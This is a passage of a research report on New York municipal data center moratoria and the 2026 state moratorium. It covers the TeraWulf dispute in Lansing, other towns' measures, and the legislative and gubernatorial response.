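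Cuddy & Feder's figure of at least 20 comes from an undated post, which the firm almost certainly published between 5 and 13 July, about three months after the April inventory. The firm wrote that the governor had neither signed nor vetoed the June bill "over a month" after the legislature acted, which puts the post after 4 July. The firm did not mention the governor's order, which it would hardly have left out of an article on moratoria if it had already been issued.

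That gap explains most of the disagreement, but 20 is still well above the 12 moratoria in the first table. Adding the four uncertain laws makes 16, and the three permanent bans bring the total to 19. The firm may also have counted some proposals as active. It knew of only two pending local laws, although York, Lockport, East Greenbush and Brookhaven all had hearings scheduled for July. The firm's total is plausible, but readers cannot check it without a list of towns.

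After the order, the Rockefeller Institute counted 17 municipalities with moratoria or permanent restrictions. East Greenbush and Brookhaven voted after 14 July, so at most 15 of them acted before that date. The first table also totals 15, but the Institute's update names only nine municipalities, so the two lists may differ.

### From live projects to precaution

In July 2024, North Tonawanda and Dryden adopted moratoria covering both cryptocurrency mining and data centers. No New York municipality is known to have adopted a measure in 2025, unless Perth acted that year. Lansing considered one in autumn 2025, but its board voted unanimously to withdraw it, Tompkins Weekly reported in *Town of Lansing drops proposed moratorium on large-scale development*.

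Adoptions became more frequent in May 2026. Eight of the 15 adopted measures, counting Perth's, date from between the start of May and 7 July. Those in Manlius, DeWitt, Salina and Van Buren very probably date from the same period. North Tonawanda also approved its extension then.

New York was late by national standards. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) reports that at least 24 jurisdictions in Georgia and 34 in Michigan had imposed data center moratoria by April 2026. By early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

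The reasons for acting changed too. Dryden, Lansing, Oneonta and Lysander each responded to a particular project. By June, some towns were acting before any developer had approached them. Allegany banned data centers without a known proposal, and neither York nor Lockport had an application. The trigger is unknown for seven of the 15 adopted measures, so it is unclear which motive was more common.

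A project in one town can also alarm its neighbors. The Rockefeller Institute's list of 21 hyperscale projects includes only one proposal in Onondaga County, in Lysander. Yet seven of the 15 municipalities that adopted measures are in that county, and an eighth, Cicero, was considering one. The dispute in Lysander probably encouraged the others, though Clay's officials said they acted because they expected more development around the computer chip factories that Micron plans there.

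The legislature's vote on 4 June may have encouraged some towns, but it can't explain all the June proposals. Lockport's supervisor, Mark Crocker, said the town had not known the state was working on a moratorium, according to CNHI's *Town of Lockport to hold hearings on data centers, utility-scale battery storage*.

### East Fishkill

East Fishkill adopted a three-year moratorium, the longest initial term, in response to the largest proposal. The developer Treetop had asked NYISO to study a 1,000 MW data center beside Interstate 84. According to a statement published in Little Beacon Blog's *By Unanimous Vote, East Fishkill Town Board Passes 3 Year Moratorium*, the data center could use as much electricity as about 800,000 homes, roughly 80 times the number in the town.

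News 12's *East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that Treetop had not submitted an application or a site plan, and that East Fishkill's zoning already barred standalone data centers. The supervisor, Nicholas D'Alessandro, said a moratorium would stop any application while the town adjusted its zoning and waited for state legislation. The board approved the moratorium unanimously on 25 June, hours after a protest outside the town hall. WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026) reported that the project no longer appeared in NYISO's queue, but the Rockefeller Institute's later list, based on that queue, still includes the project.

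The moratorium probably made little immediate difference to Treetop, which would have needed a zoning change or a use variance anyway. It mainly gave the town time to decide what to allow. D'Alessandro said in May that smaller data centers might have a place in East Fishkill, which supports the argument that the town needs time to write rules. But on the day of the vote he said he saw no future for large ones in the Hudson Valley. A developer could quote that remark to argue that the board had made up its mind before studying the issue.

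### Resolutions that stopped nothing

On 1 June 2026, St. Lawrence County passed a resolution affirming local authority over where data centers go and urging all its municipalities to consider moratoria. The county did not adopt a moratorium itself, and because it had no zoning powers, it had few approvals to withhold.

St. Lawrence County has three projects on the Rockefeller Institute's hyperscale list, more than any other county except Niagara, which has five, but none of its municipalities is known to have acted before the order. In early June, Massena's planning board was still reviewing the proposal near the old Alcoa site.

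Some local governments appealed to the state instead. Auburn's city council passed a resolution on 9 July calling for a statewide moratorium, according to CNY Signal (2026). The Town of Enfield's *A Resolution in support of a 3-Year Moratorium on Data Center Siting* (2026), drafted in April, backed an earlier and longer version of the state legislation. Neither document paused any local approvals.

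### Lengths and definitions

Of the nine adopted moratoria whose length is known, six run for one year and Lysander's runs for six months. East Fishkill's and North Tonawanda's are much longer, with North Tonawanda's totaling three years after its extension. Both are in the range where New York courts have struck moratoria down, although North Tonawanda can point to a major zoning update already under way.

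Several pending proposals would impose 18-month moratoria. Newsday reported that Brookhaven's supervisor, Dan Panico, wanted that time to work out a common approach with the other nine towns in Suffolk County. Panico said they might conclude that Long Island was the wrong region for data centers.

The laws differ even more in what they cover. Winfield's applies to facilities of 500 kilowatts or more, a hundredth of the governor's threshold. A 500-kilowatt facility running continuously would use about as much electricity as 400 average homes, scaling down from the Rockefeller Institute's household comparison. Hamden's moratorium has no known minimum and covers facilities that house computing equipment mainly "for commercial gain", so it could stop a small commercial server building. These laws and York's support Cuddy & Feder's complaint that town moratoria apply to small facilities.

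Other towns' measures were narrower. Oneonta's draft exempted some public, educational, medical and low-power uses. The Town of Cicero's *Local Law #2 of 2026* (2026) would stop only zoning changes and special permits for large-scale data centers and similar heavy computing. Under that wording, a project that needed neither could still seek site plan approval.

Orangetown's proposed moratorium would exempt projects already under review, including a 60 MW expansion by the operator DataBank near a drinking water reservoir. The town already has five data centers, and residents have complained about noise from them. Opponents wanted the moratorium to cover the DataBank expansion, but the supervisor told them that the decision was up to the planning board.

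## Four towns: Dryden, Lansing, Oneonta and Lysander

Dryden, Lansing, Oneonta and Lysander all faced proposals from particular developers, but only Lansing's board withdrew a proposed moratorium, in November 2025. The board voted for a ban a year later, though a protest by landowners may have blocked the ban.

### Dryden

New York Metro Cloud proposed a cryptocurrency and data processing business at 2186 Dryden Road in Freeville. The town of Dryden had no rules for such a business. According to *New York Moratoria*, the town board adopted its 18-month moratorium in July 2024 because it lacked those rules and was concerned about the area's natural, historic, cultural and electrical resources.

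The law that replaced the moratorium on 19 February 2026 defines data centers and cryptocurrency mines, but the board did not add either to the zoning chart of allowed uses. That appears to prohibit them as the main use of a property. The law defines "accessory" data centers separately, presumably so that the town can treat a company's own server room differently.

The 18 months, counted from the board's vote, ended on 31 January 2026, 19 days before the ban. The town had drafted an extension, but it is unclear whether the board adopted it. Any gap was probably too short for a developer to gain a vested right.

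### Lansing considers a moratorium

In August 2025, TeraWulf, a Maryland company that runs bitcoin mines and AI data centers, announced an 80-year lease on 183 acres of a former coal-fired power plant in Lansing, a town of 11,000 people on Cayuga Lake. The lease gave TeraWulf the right to develop up to 400 MW, and the company expected to have the first 138 MW ready in the second half of 2026.

A month later, the town board proposed a one-year moratorium on most large construction while consultants rewrote the zoning code. Town Supervisor Ruth Groff denied that TeraWulf was the target. She told The Ithacan, the student newspaper at Ithaca College, that the board had planned the pause before it knew the company was coming.

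The history of the zoning rewrite partly supports her. The town began revising its zoning in 2018 and won a $100,000 state grant for a full rewrite in February 2025, according to Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium amid controversy over proposed AI data center*. It chose a consultant on 17 September and discussed the moratorium at the same meeting. There is less evidence that the board had planned the moratorium itself before TeraWulf's announcement.

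Hundreds of people sent written comments before the hearing on 24 September. Kristin Maushart, a resident, says in Inside Climate News' *A Data Center Could Be Coming to an Upstate New York Town* that she waited an hour to get into the room. Most speakers treated the hearing as a referendum on TeraWulf. Caroline Ashurst of the Town of Ithaca asked where the company would get its water. Sarah Lounsbery of Lansing said a one-year pause probably wouldn't be long enough.

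Todd Brewer, president of the local building trades council, opposed the moratorium. He said the project would employ at least 300 people at one time, including 100 electricians, and that the area would need the work because Cornell University was likely to cut jobs. TeraWulf's chief operating officer, Sean Farrell, promised to hire locally. He cited TeraWulf's data center in Somerset, on Lake Ontario, as evidence that the company could run an efficient site, and several Somerset residents came to support him. Farrell also told The Ithacan that the Lansing site would be developed "moratorium or not".

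The draft law's breadth made it harder to pass. It exempted houses, small subdivisions, farming and shops or offices under 3,000 square feet, but still covered far more than data centers. Peggy Coleman, president of the county chamber of commerce, asked for a shorter pause or more exemptions to protect small businesses. Rose Rennekamp, a resident, warned in comments posted by the Town of Lansing (2025) that a moratorium aimed only at data centers would "invite expensive litigation". The board kept the broad approach but widened the exemptions, and a farm family thanked it in another set of comments from the Town of Lansing (2025).

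### Why the board withdrew it

On 31 October DLA Piper, a law firm representing TeraWulf, accused board members of discussing town business on a private email list, in violation of the state's Open Meetings Law. The next day another of the company's law firms, Paul Weiss, called on the board to withdraw the moratorium and on Groff and Deputy Supervisor Joseph Wetmore to resign. Groff replied that Wetmore used the list to answer residents' questions and that the board had never deliberated there, according to Tompkins Weekly's *TeraWulf attorneys call for resignation of Lansing officials, withdrawal of moratorium*.

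On 5 November the Lansing Town Board voted 3–2 to continue with the proposed moratorium. Nine days later it canceled the next public hearing, and on 19 November it voted 4–0 to withdraw the proposal (607NewsNow, *Lansing Town Board votes unanimously to withdraw proposed moratorium on development*). The town hall was overflowing, but the members did not discuss the moratorium before voting (WSKG, *Lansing Town Board withdraws moratorium*, 2025).

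The board gave no reason. Laurie Hemmings, one of the three members who had voted to keep the moratorium, was absent, but the motion to withdraw would still have failed on a 2–2 vote if Groff and Wetmore had voted as they did on 5 November. The most likely explanation is the risk of a lawsuit. According to *Town of Lansing Withdraws Moratorium* (Gillemot, 2025), written by an opponent of the project who spoke at the meeting, TeraWulf had threatened legal action if the moratorium passed. The resolution ordered town staff to stop all work on the moratorium but, as Tompkins Weekly noted, also reserved the right to propose another one.

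TeraWulf had no site plan approval for its Lansing data center, and the town's code enforcement officer had already decided that the zoning did not allow the project, when the Cornell Daily Sun's *Lansing Board Withdraws Ordinance That Would Have Stalled TeraWulf Data Center* (2025) incorrectly reported that construction could now begin.

### What counts as "general processing"

Lansing's code did not mention data centers, so the dispute was over which existing category fit the project. The site is in the Industrial/Research district. In the first of two appeals to the zoning board of appeals, TeraWulf (2025) described its project as a high-performance computing research facility. The company cited possible partnerships with Cornell and a community college but had no formal agreements, according to *TeraWulf defends data center as 'research' amid zoning fight* (2025). In its second appeal,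 TeraWulf argued that the data center was "general processing" or a warehouse, both of which the district allows.

In December 2025 the zoning board ruled 3–2 that the data center could count as general processing, so the company did not need a use variance and could apply to the planning board for site plan approval. *TeraWulf data center clears zoning hurdle in Lansing* (2025) reported that the zoning board rejected two other arguments, presumably those about research and warehouses.

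Two environmental groups, FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now, challenged the ruling in an Article 78 proceeding in January. They argued that the zoning board had stretched an old category to cover "anything" a business might process, including data, when the term had historically meant light manufacturing or other physical work (FLX Strong, 2026). They also accused the board's chair, who cast the deciding vote, of bias, citing the chair's support for the project in private emails and public comments. The groups want the court to annul the ruling and send the question to an impartial panel, according to *Groups sue Lansing zoning board over data center ruling* (2026).

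Their textual argument seems strong. If computation is processing, almost any office that uses computers might qualify, and the category would restrict little. An opponent, identified as Nicholson in Rochester Beacon's *Data center opponents see executive order as partial win* (2026), made the same point. But the narrow vote shows that board members who heard the evidence disagreed about what the term meant. In spring 2026, a judge allowed the suit to proceed, according to 607NewsNow. No ruling on the merits had been reported by early December.

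### Lansing turns to a ban

TeraWulf presented its site plan to the planning board on 27 April 2026. The town's review continued after the governor's order in July, but officials worried that they would spend money and staff time on the application and new state rules would then require more work. On 29 September the board held a special meeting on the problem, and most speakers wanted a ban. The board asked its attorney to draft one, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026).

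The draft used the same method as Dryden's law. It defined data centers and cryptocurrency mines but left them out of the schedule of permitted uses. It also defined "general processing", which would let the town board replace the zoning board's reading of the term with its own.

On 3 November a TeraWulf subsidiary brought its own Article 78 proceeding, accusing the town of mishandling at least two public records requests and repeating the complaint about the email list. According to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests as data center ban* (2026), the company had separately threatened to sue over the ban. Its chief executive, Paul Prager, wrote to residents that TeraWulf had invested heavily under the existing rules and deserved a decision on the merits. In New York, however, spending alone does not give a developer a vested right.

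Hundreds of people attended the hearing on 17 November. *Hundreds of FLX Residents Turn Out for Data Center Ban In Lansing* (readMedia, 2026), a press release from FLX Strong, quoted speakers and supporters who objected to higher energy costs, pollution and the power of large technology companies. The next evening the board voted 3–2 for the ban, with Groff, Wetmore and Hemmings in favor. The same three had voted to keep the moratorium a year earlier.

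Wetmore acknowledged that the project might bring jobs and tax revenue but doubted that the town could enforce operating conditions over many years. "I do not want Lansing to become the test case for these new technologies," he said. Hemmings wanted to wait for state rules and more information. Judy Drake and Christine Montague voted no because they preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulations, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban as landowner protest puts outcome* (2026).

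Three votes may not be enough in Lansing, because section 265 of the Town Law requires three-fourths of the board, or four votes, to pass a zoning change if the owners of at least 20% of the affected land protest in writing. A TeraWulf representative submitted a protest at the hearing and said its signers owned more than 20%. The town was still checking the petition when the board voted, and Groff called the result "a conditional vote, basically". Whether the measure needed a fourth vote was still unresolved on 2 December, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026).

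The protest rule requires broader agreement on the board, but it does not give landowners a veto. FLX Strong understandably calls the rule undemocratic because it counts acres rather than people. Drake and Montague's stated reasons suggest that a moratorium might now win the fourth vote that the ban lacks.

Opponents also point to a petition against the project with over 19,700 signatures, 17,000 of them from New York State, according to 607NewsNow. That is far more than Lansing's population, so many of the signers must live elsewhere. The petition is evidence of regional opposition, but it doesn't show what most Lansing residents want. Groff said she believed that most residents opposed a data center.

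If the protest is valid, the ban fails and TeraWulf can continue with its application under the zoning board's ruling. The environmental groups' lawsuit would then be the main threat to the project's zoning status. If the protest is invalid, the ban takes effect and TeraWulf will probably sue. The company intended to submit updated plans and technical studies in February 2027.

### Oneonta

Eco-Yotta bought about 150 acres at 357 County Road 9 in the Town of Oneonta in January 2025. Residents said the land had been used for farming and youth soccer. The company asked the town to rezone it for an AI research facility and data center, and the request dominated board meetings for almost a year.

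Oneonta board members disagreed about whether they needed a moratorium. At a committee meeting on 2 March 2026, Teresa DeSantis and Deputy Supervisor Patricia Riddell Kent raised the idea of a pause for study and public comment. Brett Holleran wanted to skip the pause because the community had already reached a consensus, and suggested prohibiting large commercial data centers while allowing those that colleges or hospitals needed. Supervisor Will Rivera wanted to "deny the zone change" and then "pass the prohibition", according to Youngquist in *Town of Oneonta Moves Toward Data Center Ban*.

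Officials cited Dryden as a model. Youngquist reported that Dryden had prohibited data centers in 2024, but the town had adopted only a temporary moratorium that year. This mattered in Oneonta's debate because Dryden had taken the slower route that Holleran wanted to skip.

Oneonta's board introduced a moratorium on 11 March and unanimously adopted it in May, to last 12 months. Rivera said about 700 residents had signed a petition against the project. The board chose a pause over an immediate ban so that it could update the town's comprehensive plan and zoning, according to Hoodline's *Oneonta Slams The Brakes On Data Centers After Neighborhood Uproar* (2026), an AI-assisted summary that relies on a report by the television station WBNG.

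Board members had asked how much energy the project would use and whether anyone had asked the utility, New York State Electric & Gas (NYSEG), to model the effect on its system. They had also found that the town's code used the term "agri-business" without defining it. These questions and the gap in the code are evidence that the moratorium had a planning purpose, although Rivera's remarks in March are evidence against it.

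### Lysander

Lysander moved much faster. On 16 April 2026 the town board authorized its attorney to draft a moratorium. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the board adopted one lasting six months three weeks later, on 7 May, at a crowded meeting where residents opposed the proposed Ranalli data center. The data center would occupy a 120-acre campus in the town, which also contains a nature center and a state wildlife management area.

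The Town of Lysander seems to have followed proper procedure. Its *Data Center Information* (2026) page includes a county planning review, a recommendation from the town planning board and proof of legal notice. By 1 June the town had settled the makeup of a data center advisory committee, which had a meeting scheduled for 26 June.

The six months, counted from the vote, ended on 7 November 2026. It is unclear whether the board extended the moratorium or adopted new zoning. If it did neither, the developer can seek local approvals under the old code, but the state order would still be an obstacle. Central Current, a Syracuse news outlet, reported in July that the order temporarily blocked the project.

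### What a pause changed

Only Dryden is known to have followed its moratorium with permanent rules. Oneonta has until May 2027 to do the same. None of the four towns is known to have used a moratorium to write rules that would allow a large data center, though Oneonta's board discussed exceptions for institutions.

How much a town needs a moratorium depends on its existing zoning. In Oneonta, Eco-Yotta needed the town board to rezone its land, and the board could have refused, so the moratorium mainly kept other developers out while the town wrote its rules. In Lansing, the existing code was vague enough for the zoning board to allow TeraWulf's project. A moratorium in November 2025 would have given the town board time to define "general processing" itself before the planning board took up a site plan.

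Lansing also faced litigation, even though it withdrew its moratorium. Within a year, opponents had sued its zoning board and TeraWulf had sued the town. Even without a moratorium, TeraWulf did not have permission to build a year after the withdrawal. It was still revising its plans and had missed its original target of opening in 2026.

People in Lansing worried most about bills, water and noise, and hundreds of residents raised similar concerns at the Town of Tonawanda's meeting on 3 June 2026. Most of the specific claims that can be checked are about TeraWulf.

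### Water

Residents had good reason to ask about the lake, because TeraWulf had promoted the old power plant's "industrial-scale water intake system" as an advantage when it announced its lease. Farrell later said the intake had been gutted and would not be used. TeraWulf promised a closed loop instead.

Farrell estimated that filling the system for a 50 MW building would take 250,000 to 300,000 gallons. At the same rate, a 300 MW site would need a one-time fill of 1.5 to 1.8 million gallons, while a fully evaporative system of that size could use nearly twice as much every day. Tompkins Weekly cited an International Energy Agency estimate that an average 100 MW data center uses about 530,000 gallons a day, but that average is of little use for estimating water use at a site with dry cooling.

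The company's plans seem to have changed, however. According to FLX Strong's press release *VICTORY* (readMedia, 2026), TeraWulf said at the April 2026 planning board meeting that it might use up to 700,000 gallons of water a day for mist cooling in very hot weather. The water would come from Bolton Point, a utility that draws from Cayuga Lake. If the release is accurate, the earlier assurances were too broad, although the company could still truthfully say it would not use the old intake.

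TeraWulf redesigned the project again in November. The new plan has one building of about 332,000 square feet instead of four, and the company says its air-cooled system would not draw lake water for routine cooling. Because that statement covers only routine cooling, the system might still use mist on the hottest days. The planning board could settle the question by limiting water use as a condition of approval.

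A separate argument concerned water use at the Somerset site. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who represents Lansing, said state records showed large daily withdrawals from Lake Ontario and inferred that the site used a hybrid system that consumes water. TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, Kerri Langlais, replied that the records showed recirculated water and no net use.

Neither explanation fits the records well. The reported withdrawals and returns match exactly each month, which would be odd if the system lost water to evaporation. But a sealed loop should have almost nothing to withdraw or return. Kelles said the state did not require companies to meter their actual use, while Langlais said the site took metered readings. The records alone therefore cannot show how much water the site consumes.

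### Electricity and bills

Opponents did not exaggerate how much electricity the project could use. Gillemot repeated an engineering professor's calculation that the data center could draw enough for more than 200,000 homes. Tompkins Weekly cited a ratio of 75,000 homes per 100 MW, which would put a 400 MW site at 300,000 homes and the current 300 MW plan at about 225,000.

The effect on household bills is harder to estimate. New York makes data centers pay for their own connection to the grid, but utilities often charge all customers for upgrades to the rest of it. NYISO has also said that growth in data centers raises electricity prices. The residents were therefore right to expect higher bills, but no one at the Lansing meetings is known to have reliably estimated how much local bills would rise.

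TeraWulf said it would use less power when demand on the grid peaked and would spend about $15 million on local electrical upgrades for the first 138 MW, according to Inside Climate News. The promise to use less power would matter more, because the grid is under the most strain at those times, but it would be stronger as a binding condition than as a spokesperson's statement.

The company also said its power would come mostly from zero-carbon sources. Upstate New York's supply is close to 90% emission-free, according to the state's energy research authority. But a NYISO spokesperson said no one could know where the data center's power would come from, because it would draw on the whole grid. The regional average also doesn't show which plants would run more to serve a new 300 MW customer.

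### Noise

Farrell said the cooling fans would run at about 55 decibels and that a person could stand beside them without noticing. The second claim is doubtful, since 55 decibels is roughly the level of normal conversation. A figure for one fan also doesn't show how loud a large site would be, because a hundred identical fans at the same distance would be 20 decibels louder than one.

Bill Klepack, a volunteer on a Lansing committee that advises on the power plant's future, said noise could travel for miles across the lake. Residents have some reason for concern, because people in Somerset have long complained about noise from TeraWulf's cryptocurrency mine there. The company says it has made the mine quieter and that its own tests show the sound does not reach the complainants' properties. In Lansing, it now proposes to put the cooling equipment at ground level. An independent study would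 be more useful than either the complaints or the company's tests, and it would need to measure the low background noise by the lake at night.

### Land, jobs and taxes

Farmland was central to the dispute in Oneonta but much less so in Lansing, where TeraWulf would reuse a former industrial site. Even so, FLX Strong said in a November press release that the project would clear more than 40 acres of forested hillside. The release described three buildings, though TeraWulf had proposed a single-building plan about two weeks earlier. The company says the new plan needs less excavation, so the 40-acre figure may be out of date.

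The building trades' claim about jobs is plausible for construction, but permanent employment is a weaker argument for large data centers. In Genesee County, the developer Stream U.S. Data Centers expects to create 125 jobs at a 2.2 million square foot data center, for which the county's development agency offered $1.46 billion in tax subsidies. That is about $11.7 million per job, according to Central Current. The Genesee project is an expensive example, and TeraWulf's terms could be very different, but it shows why a town should ask for figures on permanent jobs and tax breaks together.

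Farrell told the September hearing that a full build-out would have $3 billion in assets and that this "goes directly into the community". Most of that value would be in buildings and equipment owned by TeraWulf or its tenants. The community's share would depend on wages, local purchases and any property tax or negotiated payments left after any exemptions.

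## How local opposition reached Albany

Anna Kelles, the assemblymember who questioned TeraWulf's water records, also sponsored the first bill for a statewide moratorium, in February 2026. Hochul still opposed a moratorium in May but imposed one in July. Residents' opposition to data centers helped change her mind, but there is much less evidence that the towns' own moratoria did.

### The February bill

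In December 2025, a month after Lansing's board withdrew its proposal, more than 50 groups called for a statewide moratorium, according to W.Media's *New York lawmakers propose temporary moratorium on data centers* (2026). They cited rising utility bills and data centers' use of resources. Kelles and State Senator Liz Krueger then introduced a bill to stop new data centers for three years (S9144 in the Senate, A10141 in the Assembly). The Senate version went to committee on 6 February.

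Kelles represents the Ithaca area, so Lansing and Dryden are in her district. A local origin is plausible for the Assembly bill but less so for the Senate bill, because Krueger and her main co-sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, represent New York City districts. BillTrack50 lists 13 Senate sponsors, of whom ten represent the city and three are from upstate: Rachel May of Syracuse, April Baskin of Buffalo and Lea Webb, whose district includes Ithaca.

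The dates also make it unlikely that town moratoria inspired the bill. When the Senate received it, North Tonawanda had the only New York moratorium known to be in force. Most of the other towns acted in May or later.

When Krueger introduced the bill, she said that "Democrats and Republicans are moving forward with exactly these kinds of moratoriums," as quoted in The Real Deal's *New York lawmakers introduce data center development moratorium* (2026). She may have meant other states, since about half a dozen had recently announced their own measures.

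The sponsors gave statewide reasons for the bill. In *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country*, a press release from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigned for the bill, Gonzalez said data centers were straining the grid and polluting without oversight. Kelles wanted a full assessment before any more were built. S&P Global reported that the bill's text cited fossil fuels as the source of 56% of data centers' electricity.

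Support grew during the spring. The New York State Assembly's *A10141 Summary* lists 54 cosponsors, more than a third of the chamber. They include Al Stirpe and Pamela Hunter, who represent parts of Onondaga County, where seven municipalities adopted moratoria or bans. Another is Anil Beephan Jr., a Republican from Dutchess County, where East Fishkill residents were fighting a 1,000 MW proposal. The summary doesn't include the cosponsors' reasons for signing on, but members from affected areas had an obvious reason to.

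Campaigners also lobbied the legislature directly. In May, more than 100 people, including local elected officials, rallied at the Capitol and then met with 50 legislative offices, according to Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*.

### The Tonawanda meeting

On 3 June, hundreds of residents packed a planning board meeting in the Town of Tonawanda to oppose a 300 MW data center proposed for the former Tonawanda Coke site, beside the Niagara River. "To what benefit?" asked James Gomez, who lives nearby, according to BTPM's *Residents pack meeting to oppose proposed data center at Tonawanda Coke site* (2026). Another resident compared the plan to Love Canal, the Niagara Falls neighborhood where people lived on top of buried toxic waste. Others asked for a state moratorium to allow time to study how similar projects had affected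 the places that hosted them.

Bill Conrad, the town's assemblymember, announced that he would cosponsor a moratorium. The Rockefeller Institute describes this as a response to the meeting, but he may have decided before it began. The meeting was on a Wednesday evening, and WKBW reported that he released his statement the same day. He said in the statement that his office had heard from hundreds of constituents, all in favor of the bill.

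On 29 May, the executive director of Buffalo Niagara Waterkeeper, an environmental group, wrote to legislative leaders in support of the moratorium and sent copies to Conrad and other members from western New York (Jedlicka, 2026).

Conrad is not listed as a cosponsor of A10141, but he is listed as a cosponsor of the June bill on PRIA's online bill tracker page, *Enacts the responsible data center development act*. His constituents therefore probably persuaded him to support the June bill. The meeting can't have led to the bill itself, because the Assembly had already sent it to committee on 1 June. The bill would also have passed the Assembly without Conrad's vote, since it received 26 more votes than it needed.

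Two days after the meeting, State Senator Jeremy Zellner spoke near the site and called the bill's passage a victory for Tonawanda. BTPM's *Lawmakers urge Hochul to sign one-year data center moratorium* (2026) quotes him as saying that the community had "put the issue on the radar of lawmakers across New York". That gives Tonawanda too much credit, since Krueger and Kelles had introduced the proposal four months earlier. But the meeting may have strengthened support in the session's last days, when legislators were deciding whether to bring a moratorium to a vote.

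Tonawanda had this influence without a moratorium of its own. Its supervisor, John Flynn, was concerned about the project's electricity use, which he compared to the combined use of every home and business in Tonawanda and neighboring Amherst. But he opposed a town moratorium and said a state one would make the matter "a moot point", according to Audacy. According to WBEN's report *Flynn*, some residents were still asking the town board to discuss a three-year moratorium later in June, while the supervisor waited to see whether Hochul would sign the state bill.

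### The legislature votes

Long budget negotiations left the legislature only about a week for policy at the end of its session. To save time, legislators combined language from five data center bills, including the moratorium, according to Kelles's newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026). *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (King, 2026) reported that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the June bill, which set a one-year pause, a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years.

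The Assembly passed the bill by 102 votes to 39 on 4 June, and the Senate followed by 44 to 16. PRIA records a 43–17 vote that day, apparently the Senate's. Beephan was among the cosponsors. Newsday described both votes as largely along party lines, while the New York Public Interest Research Group, which supported the bill, emphasized "bipartisan support" in its press release (NYPIRG, 2026). These descriptions could both be true if a few Republicans joined a mostly Democratic majority.

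Democratic leaders said they acted after hearing from residents and local governments that felt overwhelmed, according to Newsday. Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee and sponsored the bill there, opened the debate by saying residents across the state were worried and confused about data centers. May said the projects raised questions for local boards that were "beyond their normal capacity." These remarks are the best evidence that concerns in the towns reached the legislature, but they are about towns' struggles to review large projects, not the moratoria some of them had adopted.

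Kelles's newsletter lists energy demand, pollution, the loss of farmland, electronic waste and utility bills as the reasons for the bill. It does not mention town moratoria. Gonzalez does not mention them either in her statement after the vote, in which she thanks Food & Water Watch and a coalition of environmental justice groups (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

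The two sponsors also gave different figures for demand. Gonzalez's statement lists 28 large data centers in NYISO's queue, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW. Kelles put demand at more than 12 GW, which is close to NYISO's total for all large users.

Opponents of the bill argued that the state was overriding the towns. Republican legislators said Democrats were taking control from local governments. Mark Masse, who heads Genesee County's economic development agency, called the moratorium another attempt to "thwart home rule and local decision making", according to King. His agency wanted the Stream data center, and he said construction could start within weeks if local governments approved it.

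Local opinion was divided, as Masse's objection shows. A state moratorium would help residents of Tonawanda who wanted to stop a project and frustrate officials in Genesee County who wanted to build one. Construction unions, often allies of the Democrats, also lobbied against the bill because their members would lose work.

### Hochul calls it a local decision

In her State of the State address on 14 January, Hochul said data center developers should "pay their fair share for the power they use", according to S&P Global. Her administration followed in February with the Public Service Commission's proceeding on large users.

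Governor Hochul did not initially support a statewide moratorium. In May she told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium", and said she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). When asked about the legislators' proposal on 28 May, she replied, "This is a local decision for municipalities" (French, 2026, *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium*). She added that land use was a matter for local governments, though she was looking at the issue "intensely".

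Her answer was correct about zoning. But a town can't set electricity rates or decide how much new demand the state's grid should take on, and many residents were worried about both.

Campaigners made the more practical objection that small towns were outmatched. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit that opposes the Lansing project, said volunteers on planning boards should not have to take on billionaires and "their white-shoe law firms". "We need state-level intervention," she said, as quoted in *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). A Change.org petition, *NY Just Passed a Moratorium on Data Centers*, repeated the argument after the legislature's vote and urged Hochul to sign. It had only 579 signatures, so it is better evidence of what campaigners argued than of public support.

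Lansing's experience supports Nicholson's view. The town withdrew its proposed moratorium within three weeks of receiving letters from two of TeraWulf's law firms. Even Will Rivera, the Oneonta supervisor who drafted his town's moratorium, told Dalban that many local governments struggled to get information about data centers. Dalban also reported that developers had persuaded some local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements about their projects.

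On 3 June, with the legislature about to vote, Hochul responded much more warmly to the bill than she had six days earlier. She declined to take a position but said that "the status quo can't continue" and that she would consider the one-year moratorium with that in mind. She also said that communities with data centers needed to benefit more from them. The day before, Heastie had said publicly that he was comfortable passing the bill.

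### The Siena poll

The first good measure of public opinion came later that month, when Siena Research Institute polled 1,120 registered New York voters from 17 to 23 June. The poll, reported in Siena's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026), had a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. It asked whether "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers in New York" would be good or bad for the state, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*.

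Among respondents, 46% answered "good" and 21% answered "bad." The other 33% were in the middle, did not know or refused to answer. The 46% is a plurality, although WSHU (2026) called it majority support.

Support for the moratorium crossed party lines, though the legislature had mostly split by party. Among Democrats, 53% thought it would be good for the state. More Republicans and independents also thought it would be good than bad, by 40% to 27% and 40% to 24% respectively. On Long Island, where Newsday and Siena polled a larger group of 412 voters, 47% thought it would be good and 19% bad, close to the statewide figures.

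Don Levy, Siena's director, told Newsday that the undecided third of voters were either torn or did not know enough, and that "they could be wooed". A politician looking at the poll would have seen little risk in supporting a moratorium and some possible benefit.

The poll did not cover town moratoria or whether people wanted data centers at all. In a July survey of 600 likely voters for the Empire Center, a policy group in Albany, a majority said they would allow data centers that took steps to prevent higher electricity prices. The two results are compatible because a voter can want a pause while the state writes rules and accept data centers afterwards.

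### The order and her explanation

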